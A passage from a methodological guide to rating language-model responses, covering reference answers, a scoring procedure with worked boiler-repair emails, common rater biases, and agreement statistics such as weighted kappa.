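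Feng and colleagues got reference answers with less work by starting from published texts by professional writers and creating prompts to match. For some tasks, a model read a text and described a prompt that could have led to it. For others, people removed paragraphs from a text, the prompt asked a model to fill the gap, and the missing paragraphs became the reference answer. This method yields thousands of references, but the original writer never saw the prompt and may have been trying to do something else.

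A project can also supply a list of requirements instead of a full answer, similar to the short list of prompt-specific contents that can accompany a general rubric. The list takes less work to write and gives raters no wording to copy. But raters may still not know how good the whole response could be, since an email can contain every item on the list and read badly.

### Prompts with many ideal responses

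A prompt that asks for a poem or a slogan has more than one ideal response. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended prompts, which have no single right answer, from real conversations with chatbots. They took 15 responses to each of 50 such prompts and asked 25 people to rate every response from 1 to 5. The raters often disagreed, and their scores for some responses spread widely across the scale.

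However, a scale with an ideal at the top needs only a highest level of quality, which any number of responses can reach. Jiang and colleagues report that people may prefer different responses to a prompt, but those responses often get similar average ratings. They take this to mean that several responses can be equally good. That reading is reasonable, but strong disagreement between raters can also produce similar averages. If half the raters love one metaphor and dislike another, and the other half feel the reverse, both metaphors get middling averages. A project with one rater per response would record only that rater's taste.

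Raters are less likely to exclude good responses if they describe the ideal by its effect on the reader. One of the prompts was "Write a metaphor about time". Most good answers would fall short of an ideal that compares time to a river. If the rater instead decides that the metaphor should make the reader notice something about time and hold up when the reader thinks about it, metaphors that have nothing in common can each get a 5. Imagining two very different ideals before reading the response also helps, because what they share is more likely to be a real requirement.

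When 25 models each wrote 50 responses to the same prompt, the 1,250 metaphors fell into two main groups, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". A rater who has read forty river metaphors may come to expect one, or may be so tired of them that they give a good one a 2. Neither reaction relates to what the user asked for. The user sees only one response but may still have wanted something less familiar, so the rubric should specify whether originality counts. If it does, the rubric should also specify whether to compare a metaphor with what people usually write or with the other responses in the batch.

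### Raters with different ideals

Two raters can also disagree about what a prompt requires, even if both know the subject well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared answers by three experts and several language models to questions about research on microbes and cancer. The experts' long-form answers overlapped with one another less than the models' did. One likely reason is that the experts' answers were shorter, often giving one or two key points where the models listed several.

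This is only indirect evidence about ideal responses. An expert who writes down two points may recognize a third when somebody else mentions it, and would then have given a high score to a longer answer that included it. But the result suggests that a single expert's draft is a narrow standard, because the models' answers matched the three experts' combined answer better than they matched any individual expert's. A project that has the resources should therefore ask several people for their main points and merge them, rather than pick the best single draft. The merged list then needs pruning, since the ideal response to a short question may have room for only two of the points.

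Raters can picture different ideal responses without harm if they still give the same score. One may picture a formal email about the boiler and another a friendly one, and both may give a response a 4 because its last sentence repeats the request. Their scores will differ if one thinks a 5 must mention temporary heating and the other considers that padding. Comparing written notes on a few prompts reveals such differences before they affect thousands of scores.

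Arnal and colleagues give some evidence that a shared list of requirements helps raters agree. The person who wrote each question also wrote a checklist of 5 to 10 things that a good answer would do. Two experts then scored each response from 1 to 5 on five general criteria, such as reasoning and communication, and marked each checklist item as met, partly met or missed. The two experts' average scores on the general criteria had a correlation of only 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the share of the checklist they marked as met.

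The better agreement may have had causes other than the shared checklist. Each item covered a narrower question, so the experts had less to weigh up, and many checklists had more items than criteria, which tends to make an average steadier. Experts could also agree on the checklist and still disagree on quality. Still, two experts without a shared list of requirements barely agreed on which responses were better, even though both worked in the field and had the same definitions of the criteria.

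### Fifteen raters with a reference answer for a 5

A complete reference answer might settle more of these differences, especially at the top of the scale. In *LLM-as-a-Judge & Reward Model*, Son, Ko and colleagues (2024) collected ratings made with such answers for KUDGE, a dataset for testing how well models judge responses in Korean. They wrote 90 prompts, mostly about Korean culture, and had 31 language models respond. The prompts included creative writing, proposals for solving social problems, and questions with more definite answers.

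GPT-4 drafted the reference answers with the help of web searches. Two of the researchers independently corrected the drafts, and one of them combined the corrections. Fifteen native Korean speakers, five from the research team and ten hired, then rated the models' responses from 1 to 5. They had half an hour of training, a rubric and a reference answer that represented a score of 5, and they had to justify their scores. Two people rated each response, and each rating took about two and a half minutes.

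The two raters gave the same score 52.2 per cent of the time and were within one point of each other 83.85 per cent of the time. Two people scoring at random, using all five scores equally often, would match 20 per cent of the time and be within one point 52 per cent of the time. The raters agreed much more often than that, but they still gave different scores to almost half the responses.

Raters agreed most on responses that scored 1, and agreement fell steadily as scores rose to 5. Son and colleagues conclude that people commonly agree on what is poor but often differ on what is excellent. This is a problem for the method, because the reference answer was meant to define excellence. Raters likely differed because the reference answer showed them one way to earn a 5, and they had to decide for themselves how a quite different response compared with it. Chance could also explain part of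 the pattern. If poor responses were much more common than excellent ones, two raters would agree on a 1 more often than on a 5 even if they were equally unsure about both.

The study can't show whether the reference answer improved agreement, because every rater had one. The figures suggest that a reference answer, a rubric and a short training session aren't enough to make raters interchangeable.

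### Responses that are better than the rater could write

If a model writes better than the rater, the rater may be unable to imagine a better response than the one on the screen. OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 test of how models respond in conversations about health, shows that this can happen even to specialists. OpenAI had physicians write their own responses to the conversations, and those written unaided scored lowest in the early tests, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. Physicians could improve responses from September 2024 models by editing them, but by April 2025 GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored the physicians. National Law Review's *HealthBench* (2025) reports the same results for the physicians' unaided responses and their edits of older models' responses.

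The comparison warrants caution. GPT-4.1 did the scoring and was also one of the winners, although its judgments matched physicians' about as well as physicians' matched each other's. The test also gave credit for separate medical points, about 48,000 across all the conversations. That could favor a thorough model over a physician who writes a short answer, even if a patient would prefer the short one.

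Arnal and colleagues found the reverse for business questions in 2026, with much newer models. Two experts scored the 33 ideal answers alongside responses from six models, without knowing that a person had written the ideal answers. The ideal answers ranked first 74 per cent of the time and averaged 4.33 on the five criteria, while the best model, Fable 5, averaged 4.15 on nearly the same questions. The gap was much larger on the checklists, where the ideal answers met 94.9 per cent of the items and Fable 5, over all 413 questions, met 61.9 per cent.

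The design of this comparison favored the experts. Each expert who wrote an ideal answer had also written the checklist, so the answer was unlikely to miss much of it. The authors also had to rewrite each question or checklist, about 30 times on average, until a smaller model met no more than 60 per cent of the items. The scores on the general criteria are a fairer comparison, and on those the experts led by less than a fifth of a point.

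Both studies suggest that a project can't assume that its raters, or even its experts, would write a better response than a strong model. But raters don't need to be able to do that. A reader can notice that an email never says when the tenant is at home without being able to write a better email from scratch. Similarly, the physicians improved the 2024 models' responses, even though their own unaided responses scored lower than the ones they improved. A rater looking at a strong response should therefore ask what they would change, not whether they could have written it.

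A rater can work out the ideal response only if they can find the faults that matter. Someone who knows nothing about medicine will find little to change in a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose, and will rate it 5. The 5 then means that the rater doesn't know how to improve the response, even though a better one is possible. To address this, projects can match raters to subjects they know, give them time to look things up, and let them decline prompts they can't judge.

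A rater may also find something in a strong response that the imagined ideal lacked. For example, a rater who hadn't thought of temporary heating might read an email that includes a question about it and see at once that a tenant in January would want it. The rater should then raise the ideal, but should never lower it while rating responses to the same prompt, even if most of them are weak. After raising it, the rater should go back to the responses already scored, because there may now be a clear way to improve one that got a 5.

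### Reference answers that do not deserve a 5

Projects often take their reference answers from existing collections, but raters don't always score them highly. Hosking and colleagues mixed reference texts with responses by four language models to prompts for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. They report that the reference texts, which included summaries by professional writers, received the lowest overall scores of the five sources.

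Their figures support this for only one of their two groups of raters. Among people who checked each text for errors before giving an overall score, the references had the lowest average, 3.50, though the next lowest source averaged 3.51. Among people who gave only an overall score, the references averaged 3.62 and came third of five. In both groups, at least two models scored higher than the references. A project that had declared the references ideal would have given its top score to writing that these raters placed between 3 and 4.

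Experts wrote the ideal answers in *EuroExec* about situations they knew first-hand, but other experts gave those answers 4.33 out of 5. Some of the gap may come from raters who rarely give a 5 to anything, but it also fits the simpler explanation that a knowledgeable colleague can usually suggest an improvement.

Feng and colleagues avoid the problem by placing the reference answer at 4. Their guidelines for filling in missing paragraphs give a 5 to a response that is better than the reference and a 4 to one of similar quality. A response that fits the surrounding text and has no errors but is weaker than the reference gets a 3. Responses with faults such as factual errors or a change of narrator get a 1 or 2, regardless of the reference.

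This leaves room for a model to do better than the person who wrote the reference. When experts picked the best of four texts, three by models and one by the original writer, they chose a model's text for 137 of 1,302 prompts. The researchers replaced the originals for those prompts with the experts' choices. Otherwise, a response could have earned a 5 on those prompts for being better than a weak text.

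Fixing the reference at 4 has drawbacks too. A 5 covers everything from slightly better than the reference to far better, so more responses will get a 5 as models improve. A 4 also means something different for each prompt, depending on how good the reference is. A project could instead have experts score each reference with the ordinary rubric and show raters that score with a note on the reference's faults. Even a reference that scored a 3 would then be useful, because raters would know its score.

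Even an excellent reference can mislead raters who treat it as a template, because they may take points off for a different order, length or example. The guidelines in *HoWToBench* tell raters that a difference in length from the reference is not an error, and that the text doesn't have to match the reference as long as it is coherent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* used reference answers in a neutral style, without the bullet points and headings that models tend to use, so that format would have less influence. The paper concedes that one reference can't cover all the acceptable answers to an open-ended question.

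It also adjusted the references to between 150 and 400 words. Similar lengths make references easier to compare across subjects, but some questions need only two sentences. For those questions, a 150-word reference is worse than a good short answer, and a rater who trusts the reference will mark the short answer as incomplete.

Resemblance to a reference is a poor guide to quality. Arnal and colleagues compared the models' responses with the experts' ideal answers using ROUGE and BLEU, two standard measures of shared wording, and found correlations with the human scores of only 0.37 and 0.27. Raters therefore shouldn't expect a good response to sound like the reference. If the budget allows, showing them two references that take different approaches teaches this better than an instruction does.

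Using a model to draft references is also risky because many models write alike. A model's reference for the metaphor prompt would very probably have been about a river. Raters who used it might then favor models that share its habits, and the team would have trouble noticing.

### Testing whether an imagined ideal helps

The advice to imagine an ideal response first is based on practice and on the assumption, which seems reasonable, that it makes raters more accurate. The studies above don't test that assumption. Hosking and colleagues told all their raters to work out what they expected. Son and colleagues gave all of theirs a reference answer, and so did Feng and colleagues for the missing paragraphs. None of the three studies had a comparison group that went straight to the responses.

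A project could run the missing comparison on its own prompts at modest cost. It would randomly split its raters into two groups and give both the same rubric and the same responses to perhaps fifty prompts. One group would answer the five questions in writing before seeing a response. The other would spend as long rereading the rubric, because otherwise any improvement in the first group's ratings might come from working more slowly.

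The project could compare how well raters agree within each group, but raters can agree and still be wrong. It should therefore also plant faults in some good responses, for example by deleting the repair request from a boiler email or adding a date the tenant never gave. If the raters who wrote down an ideal took more points off for these faults, the extra minutes would be worth paying for. If they only gave fewer 5s to everything, they would be harsher but no more accurate.

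## Scoring a response against the ideal

A rater who has an ideal in mind still has to work out how far a particular response falls short of it, and how much that matters to the user. The procedure below suits most prompts:

1. Read the prompt and note any limits it sets, such as a length or a format.
2. Form the ideal before looking at the response.
3. Read the whole response, including the end.
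4. Check its facts. Look up any claim the user would rely on, and compare names, dates and numbers with those in the prompt.
5. List the ways in which the response falls short of the ideal.
6. Decide which of these shortfalls matter to the user.
7. Choose the level whose description fits.
8. Write a one-sentence reason for the score.

Steps 5 and 6 are separate because a rater who does both at once may end up counting faults without considering how serious they are. A landlord would still send an engineer if the boiler email had three misplaced commas, but the email would be useless if it left out the repair request. The written reason in step 8 helps reviewers tell whether a 2 came from a serious fault or from a misreading.

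### What raters read and what they skip

Step 3 is needed because raters often don't finish a response. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, De Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 crowd workers read responses before comparing them. The text was blurred until the workers moved the mouse over it. Three workers judged each of 1,000 pairs of responses. They skipped few words at the start of a response and more toward the end, especially in the response they went on to reject.

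Workers who disagreed with each other had read about as much of the text as workers who agreed, so skipping did no visible harm in this study. But these workers were comparing responses, and a worker can stop comparing once one response is clearly worse. A score has to cover everything the user will read, because an email can be excellent for 100 words and then break off mid-sentence or end with a threat.

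In 54 per cent of trials, the workers went back to something they had already read. Workers who agreed with each other reread more often. Those who disagreed went back and forth between the two responses more often, and de Langis and colleagues take this as a sign of indecision. The study can't show that rereading causes agreement, because an easy pair might lead workers both to agree and to take a last look at the response they had chosen.

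That last look may also do little to correct a mistake. In 38 per cent of trials, workers reread the response they chose, but they reread the prompt in only 26 per cent and the rejected response in 25 per cent. When scoring, a rater would do better to reread the prompt first, because a limit such as "about 120 words" is easy to forget, and then any passage for which they took off a point.

### Three boiler emails

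The three responses below are all between 100 and 110 words long, so length doesn't decide any of the scores. The first earns a 5:

> Hi [first name],
>
> Could you get someone out this week to fix the boiler at [address], please? It stopped working on [date].
>
> The fault, as far as I can tell, is [symptoms and any error code], in case the engineer asks.
>
> I'll be in on [days and times]. Would any of those suit? If not, tell me what would and I'll try to be here.
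>
> You're welcome to give the engineer my number, [phone number], so that we can sort out the time between us. If nobody can come this week, please let me know so that I can make other arrangements.
>
> Thanks very much,
> [name]

The landlord learns at once what is wrong and what to do, and the tenant only has to fill in the blanks. A rater who had imagined a formal email might hesitate over "Hi" and "get someone out", but nothing in the prompt rules out a friendly tone. The rater looks for a change that would help and finds none, so the reason could be "Ready to send, and the landlord has everything needed to book a visit."

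The second response earns a 4:

> Dear [name],
>
> I am writing to report that the boiler at [address] has stopped working. It failed on [date], with these symptoms: [what happens, and any error code].
>
> Please could you arrange for a heating engineer to inspect and repair it this week? If you pass these details on, the engineer may be able to order parts before the visit.
>
> Please also let me know which day they are coming, and whether I should move anything away from the boiler beforehand. My number is [phone number] if you or the engineer would prefer to call.
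>
> Thank you for your help.
>
> Kind regards,
> [name]

The tenant could send this email too, but the rater can name two small improvements. The email doesn't include times when the tenant is at home, so the landlord or the engineer will have to ask. The opening words, "I am writing to report that", add nothing. Neither fault would stop the repair, so the email doesn't drop to a 3. The rater could write, "The email is ready to send, but it should include times when someone can let the engineer in."

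The third response earns a 2:

> Dear [name],
>
> I have been a good tenant for three years and have never once paid late. My neighbors tell me that their landlord answers messages within the hour, which is more than I can say for you. With two small children in the flat, I expect to be treated with some respect.
>
> Winter is hard enough already. Last year it was the windows, and nobody dealt with those until March. Now the boiler has gone, and I suppose I will have to wait just as long again.
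>
> I expect you to deal with this immediately. If you don't, I will stop paying rent.
>
> [name]

This email should get a 2, though a hurried rater might give it a 3 because the grammar is clean and the length is right. Checking it against the prompt shows that the model invented the three years, the neighbors, the children and the windows. The boiler first appears after several complaints, and the threat could get the tenant into trouble. An editor would have to replace almost all of it. It is better than a 1 because the landlord could still work out that the boiler is broken and that the tenant wants it repaired. The rater's reason could be "Hostile and full of invented facts, with the fault buried near the end."

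### Two responses to the same prompt

When a rater scores two responses in a row, the first can change how the second one looks, even though the ideal stays the same. The formal email may seem like a 5 right after the angry one. The rater should therefore score one response and write down the reason before opening the other.

Reading the second response can also reveal a fault in the first. If the friendly email gives access times and the rater then notices the formal one lacks them, the rater should lower the formal email's score from 5 to 4.

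Scores can swing widely when a rater has no fixed standard. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one person in PRISM, a public dataset of human ratings from 1 to 100, scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The paper treats this as a sign that the rater had no real preference, but the rater may have been comparing the reply with the others shown. PRISM's raters scored up to four models' responses to the same opening prompt (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026, *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*), so a plain greeting may have scored 100 beside bad replies and 10 beside better ones.

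Showing raters two responses together also has advantages. Hosking and colleagues showed their raters two at a time and asked for a separate score for each, because earlier research had found that raters agreed most when they saw several responses and scored each one. A direct comparison can also reveal differences that separate scores miss. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write legal documents at three intended levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged them. Lawyers who compared two documents chose the one meant to be better 66.9 per cent of the time. When lawyers scored documents with a rubric, the one meant to be better scored higher only 54.2 per cent of the time, counting each tie as half a win. The rubrics awarded points for specific contents, and both documents got the same points on about three-quarters of the criteria.

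A rater can gain some of this sensitivity by asking, after scoring both responses, which one the user would rather have. If the answer contradicts the scores, the rater has probably missed a fault or given too much weight to a small one.

The rater shouldn't see anyone else's score before giving their own. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) concludes that model judges are less independent when they receive an earlier score along with the text. The test didn't involve human raters, but hiding earlier scores from them has no downside.

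### Four hard cases

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *Diverging Preferences* that most disagreements between annotators come from factors such as vague prompts and the style of the responses, rather than from random mistakes. A project can therefore prevent some disagreement by writing down how to score common hard cases. The decisions below use the boiler rubric.

Good style doesn't make up for a false claim. If a tenant asks for an email about a broken boiler without saying when it failed, a graceful draft that says it failed on Tuesday gets a 3, because the tenant has to correct one detail before sending it. The score should be lower still if the user is unlikely to notice the error or could be harmed by it. An answer that explains how to relight a boiler but gives the steps in an unsafe order gets a 1, however clear it is.

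The tenant asked for an email of about 120 words and got one with the right content but 360 words long. If padding runs through every sentence, the email scores a 2, because the tenant would have to rewrite most of it. If the first 120 words form a complete email and the tenant can delete the rest as a block, it scores a 3. Some rubrics encourage length. One that Jiang and colleagues wrote for a model judge calls for "comprehensive information" for a 5, which suits a research question better than a short email.

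**A needless refusal** is a 1, however polite. If the model replies that it can't get involved in legal disputes and recommends a lawyer, the tenant still has no email. A good email with an unnecessary warning underneath is a 4, because the tenant can ignore the warning. A refusal is a fault only when the request was reasonable. Hosking and colleagues gave their raters the same rule, and added that a poor attempt at an answer doesn't count as a refusal.

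A response can differ from the ideal the rater imagined and still deserve a 5. For example, the rater might imagine an email to a landlord as a few paragraphs, but the response lists three possible times for a visit and asks the landlord to reply with A, B or C. The rater should picture the landlord reading it. If the landlord would understand it and could answer within seconds, and the rater can't name an improvement, it gets a 5.

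Raters may need to make an effort to be fair to unfamiliar answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (2025) reports that annotators systematically favor familiar text, and finds signs of this in existing comparison data. But *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025) found the opposite among experts judging creative writing. For each point by which a model judge scored one text as more novel than another, the odds that experts would prefer it rose by 88 per cent. For the general public, on a different set of texts, the increase was 24 per cent and could have been due to chance. Both results can be true if experts value originality more than other readers do.

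### Errors that many raters share

Some errors recur across raters, so averaging more scores won't remove them. Each leaves a sign in the data, but most of these signs can also have harmless causes. A team that suspects an error can test for it by changing one thing and keeping the rest the same.

| Error | Sign in the scores | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Halo effect | A response's criterion scores are all high or all low | Attach some responses to the wrong prompt and see whether their grammar scores fall |
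| Length | Longer responses to the same prompt score higher | Add padding to some responses and see whether their scores rise |
| Confident tone | Raters miss more errors in assertive responses | Plant the same false claim in a confident version and a hesitant one |
| Priming | Scores follow the faults on a list more closely than other faults | Give the list to only half of the raters |
| Order of presentation | Average scores differ between first and second place | Show each pair in both orders, to different raters |

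### Factual errors and a confident tone

Hosking and colleagues studied these errors in two experiments with 2023 models such as Llama 2 and Falcon 40B. In the first, crowd workers scored 900 texts from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group marked which of ten kinds of error each text contained. The researchers then estimated how much each kind lowered the score. Refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and statements that misrepresented information in the prompt lowered it much less.

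The raters may have cared less about facts, or they may not have noticed the mistakes. The labels for factual errors were also less reliable than those for refusals, which tends to make an effect look smaller than it is. The workers who marked errors had an agreement score of 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect.

In the second experiment, the researchers gave the models a hidden instruction to sound either hesitant or authoritative. Crowd workers again marked errors, and the researchers checked a sample themselves. The figures below exclude refusals.

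| Instruction to the model | Texts with factual errors, according to crowd workers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowd workers found the fewest errors in the assertive texts, which had the most by the researchers' count. The cautious texts tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts aren't neutral, but the gap between 2 and 25 per cent is too wide for that to explain much of it.

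Overall quality scores also correlated with assertiveness, at 0.68. Confident writing may have impressed the raters, or better responses may have sounded more confident, and the correlation can't distinguish between these explanations.

These error rates are out of date because today's models make different mistakes, but human readers probably still have the same weakness. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports a similar problem in more than one language, though relying on an answer isn't the same as giving it a high score.

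The crowd workers who marked errors missed most of them despite instructions to use Wikipedia or Google, so telling raters to check facts isn't enough. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), model judges with a fact-checking tool picked the more accurate of two long factual responses more reliably than human annotators did. The paper suggests that time limits and tiredness made the annotators less reliable. A project could therefore have software check the claims first and give raters the results, leaving them more time to decide how much each error matters.

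### The halo effect

A high correlation between criteria is the usual sign of a halo effect, but it can have other causes, as with HelpSteer2's scores. In *Putting HUMANS first* (2026), people rated audio models, and their scores for four separate aspects had correlations of 0.63 to 0.78 with overall satisfaction. These correlations may also have causes other than a halo effect.

*LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to isolate the halo effect among trained raters of school essays. The raters' scores on different criteria had correlations of 0.54 to 0.74. The researchers used a statistical model to remove what real differences between essays could explain. Almost no correlation remained for one set of essays (0.00 to 0.07), but more remained for another. The results depended heavily on whose scores the researchers included. The remaining correlations for people were 0.00 to 0.26 when the researchers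 fitted the model to people alone, and 0.36 to 0.59 when they added LLM judges. A project therefore can't judge its halo effect by comparing its figure with one from another study.

Hosking and colleagues showed raters some responses that belonged to a different prompt. These responses were irrelevant, but they shouldn't have contained more factual errors or contradictions than usual. Raters still marked more of both. They didn't mark more repetition, which is easier to see. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a low opinion of the response early on and then expected to find errors in it.

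Knowing who wrote a text can have a similar effect. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes model judges that praised a feature of a literary text under one author label and criticized the same feature under the other. Projects should hide from raters whether a person or a model wrote a response, and which model it was.

### Length

Chen and colleagues analyzed 29,347 PRISM ratings of responses by models from late 2023. Among responses to the same prompt, a one standard deviation increase in length (a typical amount of variation) was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher out of 100. The same increase in lists and headings was associated with a rating 1.9 points higher, and the same increase in refusals and disclaimers with a rating 2.1 points lower.

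Part of the length effect was probably justified, because half the responses had 57 words or fewer, and a longer one could often have been more useful. Personal taste also contributed, since length mattered less to participants who had asked for shorter answers in other conversations. But participants also perceived longer responses as more factual, while the density of names and numbers had almost no relation to how factual a response seemed.

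The participants' stated reasons matched the qualities they believed they saw, such as helpfulness, and had only a very weak relation to length. A reviewer who reads the one-sentence reasons can therefore catch misreadings but will probably not discover that a rater favors long responses. The project has to compare scores with word counts to find that out.

Length also explains some of the lawyers' success in *JudgmentBench*, where the better documents tended to be longer. Yang and colleagues had lawyers compare another 300 pairs in which they had reversed which document was longer. They estimate that about 66 per cent of the lawyers' advantage over guessing was associated with length. The lawyers had been right 66.9 per cent of the time, or 16.9 points above chance, so length was associated with about 11 of those points. Without those points, the lawyers would have been right about 56 per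 cent of the time, close to the 54.2 per cent for rubrics, although length may have influenced the rubric scores too. The estimate doesn't prove that the lawyers were biased towards longer documents, since careful legal analysis often needs more words.

Some raters don't favor longer responses. In *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), three annotators made 500 comparisons between stories, and the new model's longer stories did not win significantly more or less often than its shorter ones. Hosking and colleagues found that scores rose with length only until responses became repetitive.

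### Priming and order of presentation

A list of errors can change what raters pay attention to. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, the overall scores from workers who marked errors were more strongly related to almost every kind of error than the scores from workers who never saw the list.

Filling in a fixed list of faults before giving the overall score may help raters notice faults they would have missed, but it can also lead them to overlook faults that aren't on the list, such as a rude tone. Raters who write their own list of shortfalls, as in step 5, avoid some of this risk. A project that also uses a fixed list should have raters give the overall score first if the score is mainly meant to capture a user's natural reaction, and fill in the list first if it is mainly meant to reflect a careful check.

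The order of responses seems to affect people less than model judges. De Langis and colleagues found that their workers did not tend to choose either the first or the second response. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges chose between two summaries, then chose again with the order swapped. The winner changed in 24 to 53 per cent of pairs, depending on the judge.

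Both studies used comparisons, so they can't rule out that a human rater scores a response differently after reading a very good or very bad one. Projects should put responses in random order for each rater. Any single score may still be a little too high or too low because of what came before it, but no model will benefit from always coming second.

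## Measuring how far raters agree

Two raters can follow the scoring procedure carefully and still give the same boiler email a 3 and a 4. To find out how often this happens, a project needs at least two people to score the same responses without conferring, but not every response needs two scores. In *Towards Scalable Measurement of Durable Skills* (2026), experts assessed conversations for skills such as conflict resolution. About half of the conversations received a rating from one expert, and about half of those received a second rating from another expert.

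The project then has to summarize the pairs of scores in one or two numbers. The same ten pairs can show poor agreement by one measure and good agreement by another.

### Four measures of agreement

*Exact agreement* is the share of responses to which both raters gave the same score. It is easy to understand, but it treats scores of 4 and 5 as no closer than scores of 1 and 5. It also counts matches that happen by chance, which are common when raters use only two of the five scores.

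*Weighted kappa* addresses both problems. The usual version, quadratic weighted kappa, squares the gap between the two scores, so a gap of two points counts four times as much as a gap of one:

> weighted kappa = 1 − (mean squared gap between paired scores ÷ mean squared gap expected by chance)

The gap expected by chance is found by pairing every score from the first rater with every score from the second, regardless of which response each belongs to. Adding the variances of the two raters' scores and the square of the difference between their averages is a quicker way to get the same number. Kappa is 1 if all the scores match and 0 if the raters are no closer than chance. It suits two raters who have scored the same set of responses.

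*Krippendorff's alpha* extends the idea to any number of raters, and it works even when each rater has scored a different part of the data. It calculates the agreement expected by chance from all the scores pooled together. The interval version squares the gaps between scores, as quadratic weighted kappa does. The ordinal version bases the distance between two levels on how many of the scores lie between them, so it doesn't assume equal steps. *Rating the Raters* (2026) uses ordinal alpha to measure agreement within a group of people, and quadratic weighted kappa to compare each model judge with the people's median score.

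The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between responses, rather than from the raters. One form, ICC(2,1), gives the reliability of a single rater's score. Another, ICC(2,k), gives the reliability of the average of k raters' scores. A project that uses individual ratings should report ICC(2,1), and one that uses averages can report ICC(2,k).

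Some papers instead report an ordinary correlation, which doesn't reflect how harsh each rater is. If one rater gives four emails 5, 4, 3 and 2 and another gives them 4, 3, 2 and 1, the correlation is 1 and weighted kappa is 0.71, although the raters never give an email the same score.

### Two worked examples

Suppose two raters score ten boiler emails of very mixed quality:

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
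|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 5 |

The two raters match on four of the ten emails, so exact agreement is 40 per cent. They are one point apart on the other six, so the mean squared gap is 6 ÷ 10 = 0.6. Both raters average 3.6, so the mean squared gap expected by chance is the sum of their variances, 1.64 + 1.24 = 2.88. Weighted kappa is 1 − 0.6/2.88 = 0.79.

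Now suppose a better model writes ten emails, all of them good:

| Email | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater B | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 5 |

This time they match on six emails and are one point apart on four. Exact agreement rises to 60 per cent and the mean squared gap falls to 0.4. But each rater gives five 4s and five 5s, so the gap expected by chance is only 0.5, and weighted kappa is 1 − 0.4/0.5 = 0.20. The other measures that allow for chance fall in the same way:

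| Measure | Mixed emails | Good emails |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 40% | 60% |
| Within one point | 100% | 100% |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.79 | 0.20 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, interval version | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Intraclass correlation, one rater | 0.81 | 0.22 |
| Intraclass correlation, average of both raters | 0.89 | 0.36 |

Kappa falls when all the responses are good, because there are few differences in quality for the raters to agree about. As models improve, a project can therefore expect lower kappas from the same raters working just as carefully. A project could also raise kappa just by adding bad responses. If the second batch also included two very bad emails that both raters scored 1, kappa would rise from 0.20 to 0.91, even though the raters would be no better at telling the ten good emails apart.

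How much a low kappa matters depends on how the scores will be used. A kappa of 0.20 is not a concern if the scores are only needed to check whether tenants could send the emails, since both raters gave every email a 4 or 5. It is a serious problem if the scores will be used to train a model on the difference between a 4 and a 5, because these raters agree on which emails deserve which score little more often than they would by chance.

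Bunched scores don't always produce a kappa as low as in the second example. In *PsychAgent* (2026), two people rated a model acting as a psychological counselor, and about 80 per cent of their scores were 4 or 5. They gave the same score 74.2 per cent of the time, and their weighted kappa was 0.675. The remaining fifth of the scores presumably added enough spread to keep kappa from falling as low.

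The weighting also affects the result. Unweighted kappa, which treats all disagreements equally, is 0.22 for the mixed emails. Linear weighted kappa, which uses the gap between ratings rather than its square, is 0.55. For the good emails, all three versions are 0.20, because no gap is larger than one point. A figure described only as "Cohen's kappa" is therefore hard to interpret for a five-point scale.

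Many papers label these numbers with words. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a study of how models give advice, uses a scale by Landis and Koch on which 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial" and anything higher is "almost perfect". On that scale, agreement on the mixed emails is "substantial" with quadratic weights and "fair" without weights. The labels are a convention, and a reader learns more from the figure, the version of the statistic and the spread of the scores.

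Kappa is less certain when it is measured on a small sample. In *Common Law Annotations*, Lee, DeLucia and colleagues (2023) estimated from a pilot that its margin of error was about 0.1 with 50 responses and 0.05 with 400. A rise from 0.55 to 0.62 on 50 emails may therefore be due to chance.

### Ratings and comparisons of the same responses

In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) collected raters' judgments of the same data in two formats, as scores for individual responses and as choices between two responses.

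Overall agreement was similar for comparisons and ratings. This weakens the common advice to use comparisons on the grounds that choosing is easier than scoring, but it doesn't show that ratings are more reliable. The two formats offer different sets of answers, and how often raters would agree by chance depends on how they use those answers, so a small difference in kappa would be weak evidence that one format is more reliable.

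The labels from the two formats were correlated but not identical. Ties probably account for part of the difference, because a rater can give two responses a 4 and still prefer one. Some judgments may also have been unstable, or people may attend to different things when they score and when they choose.

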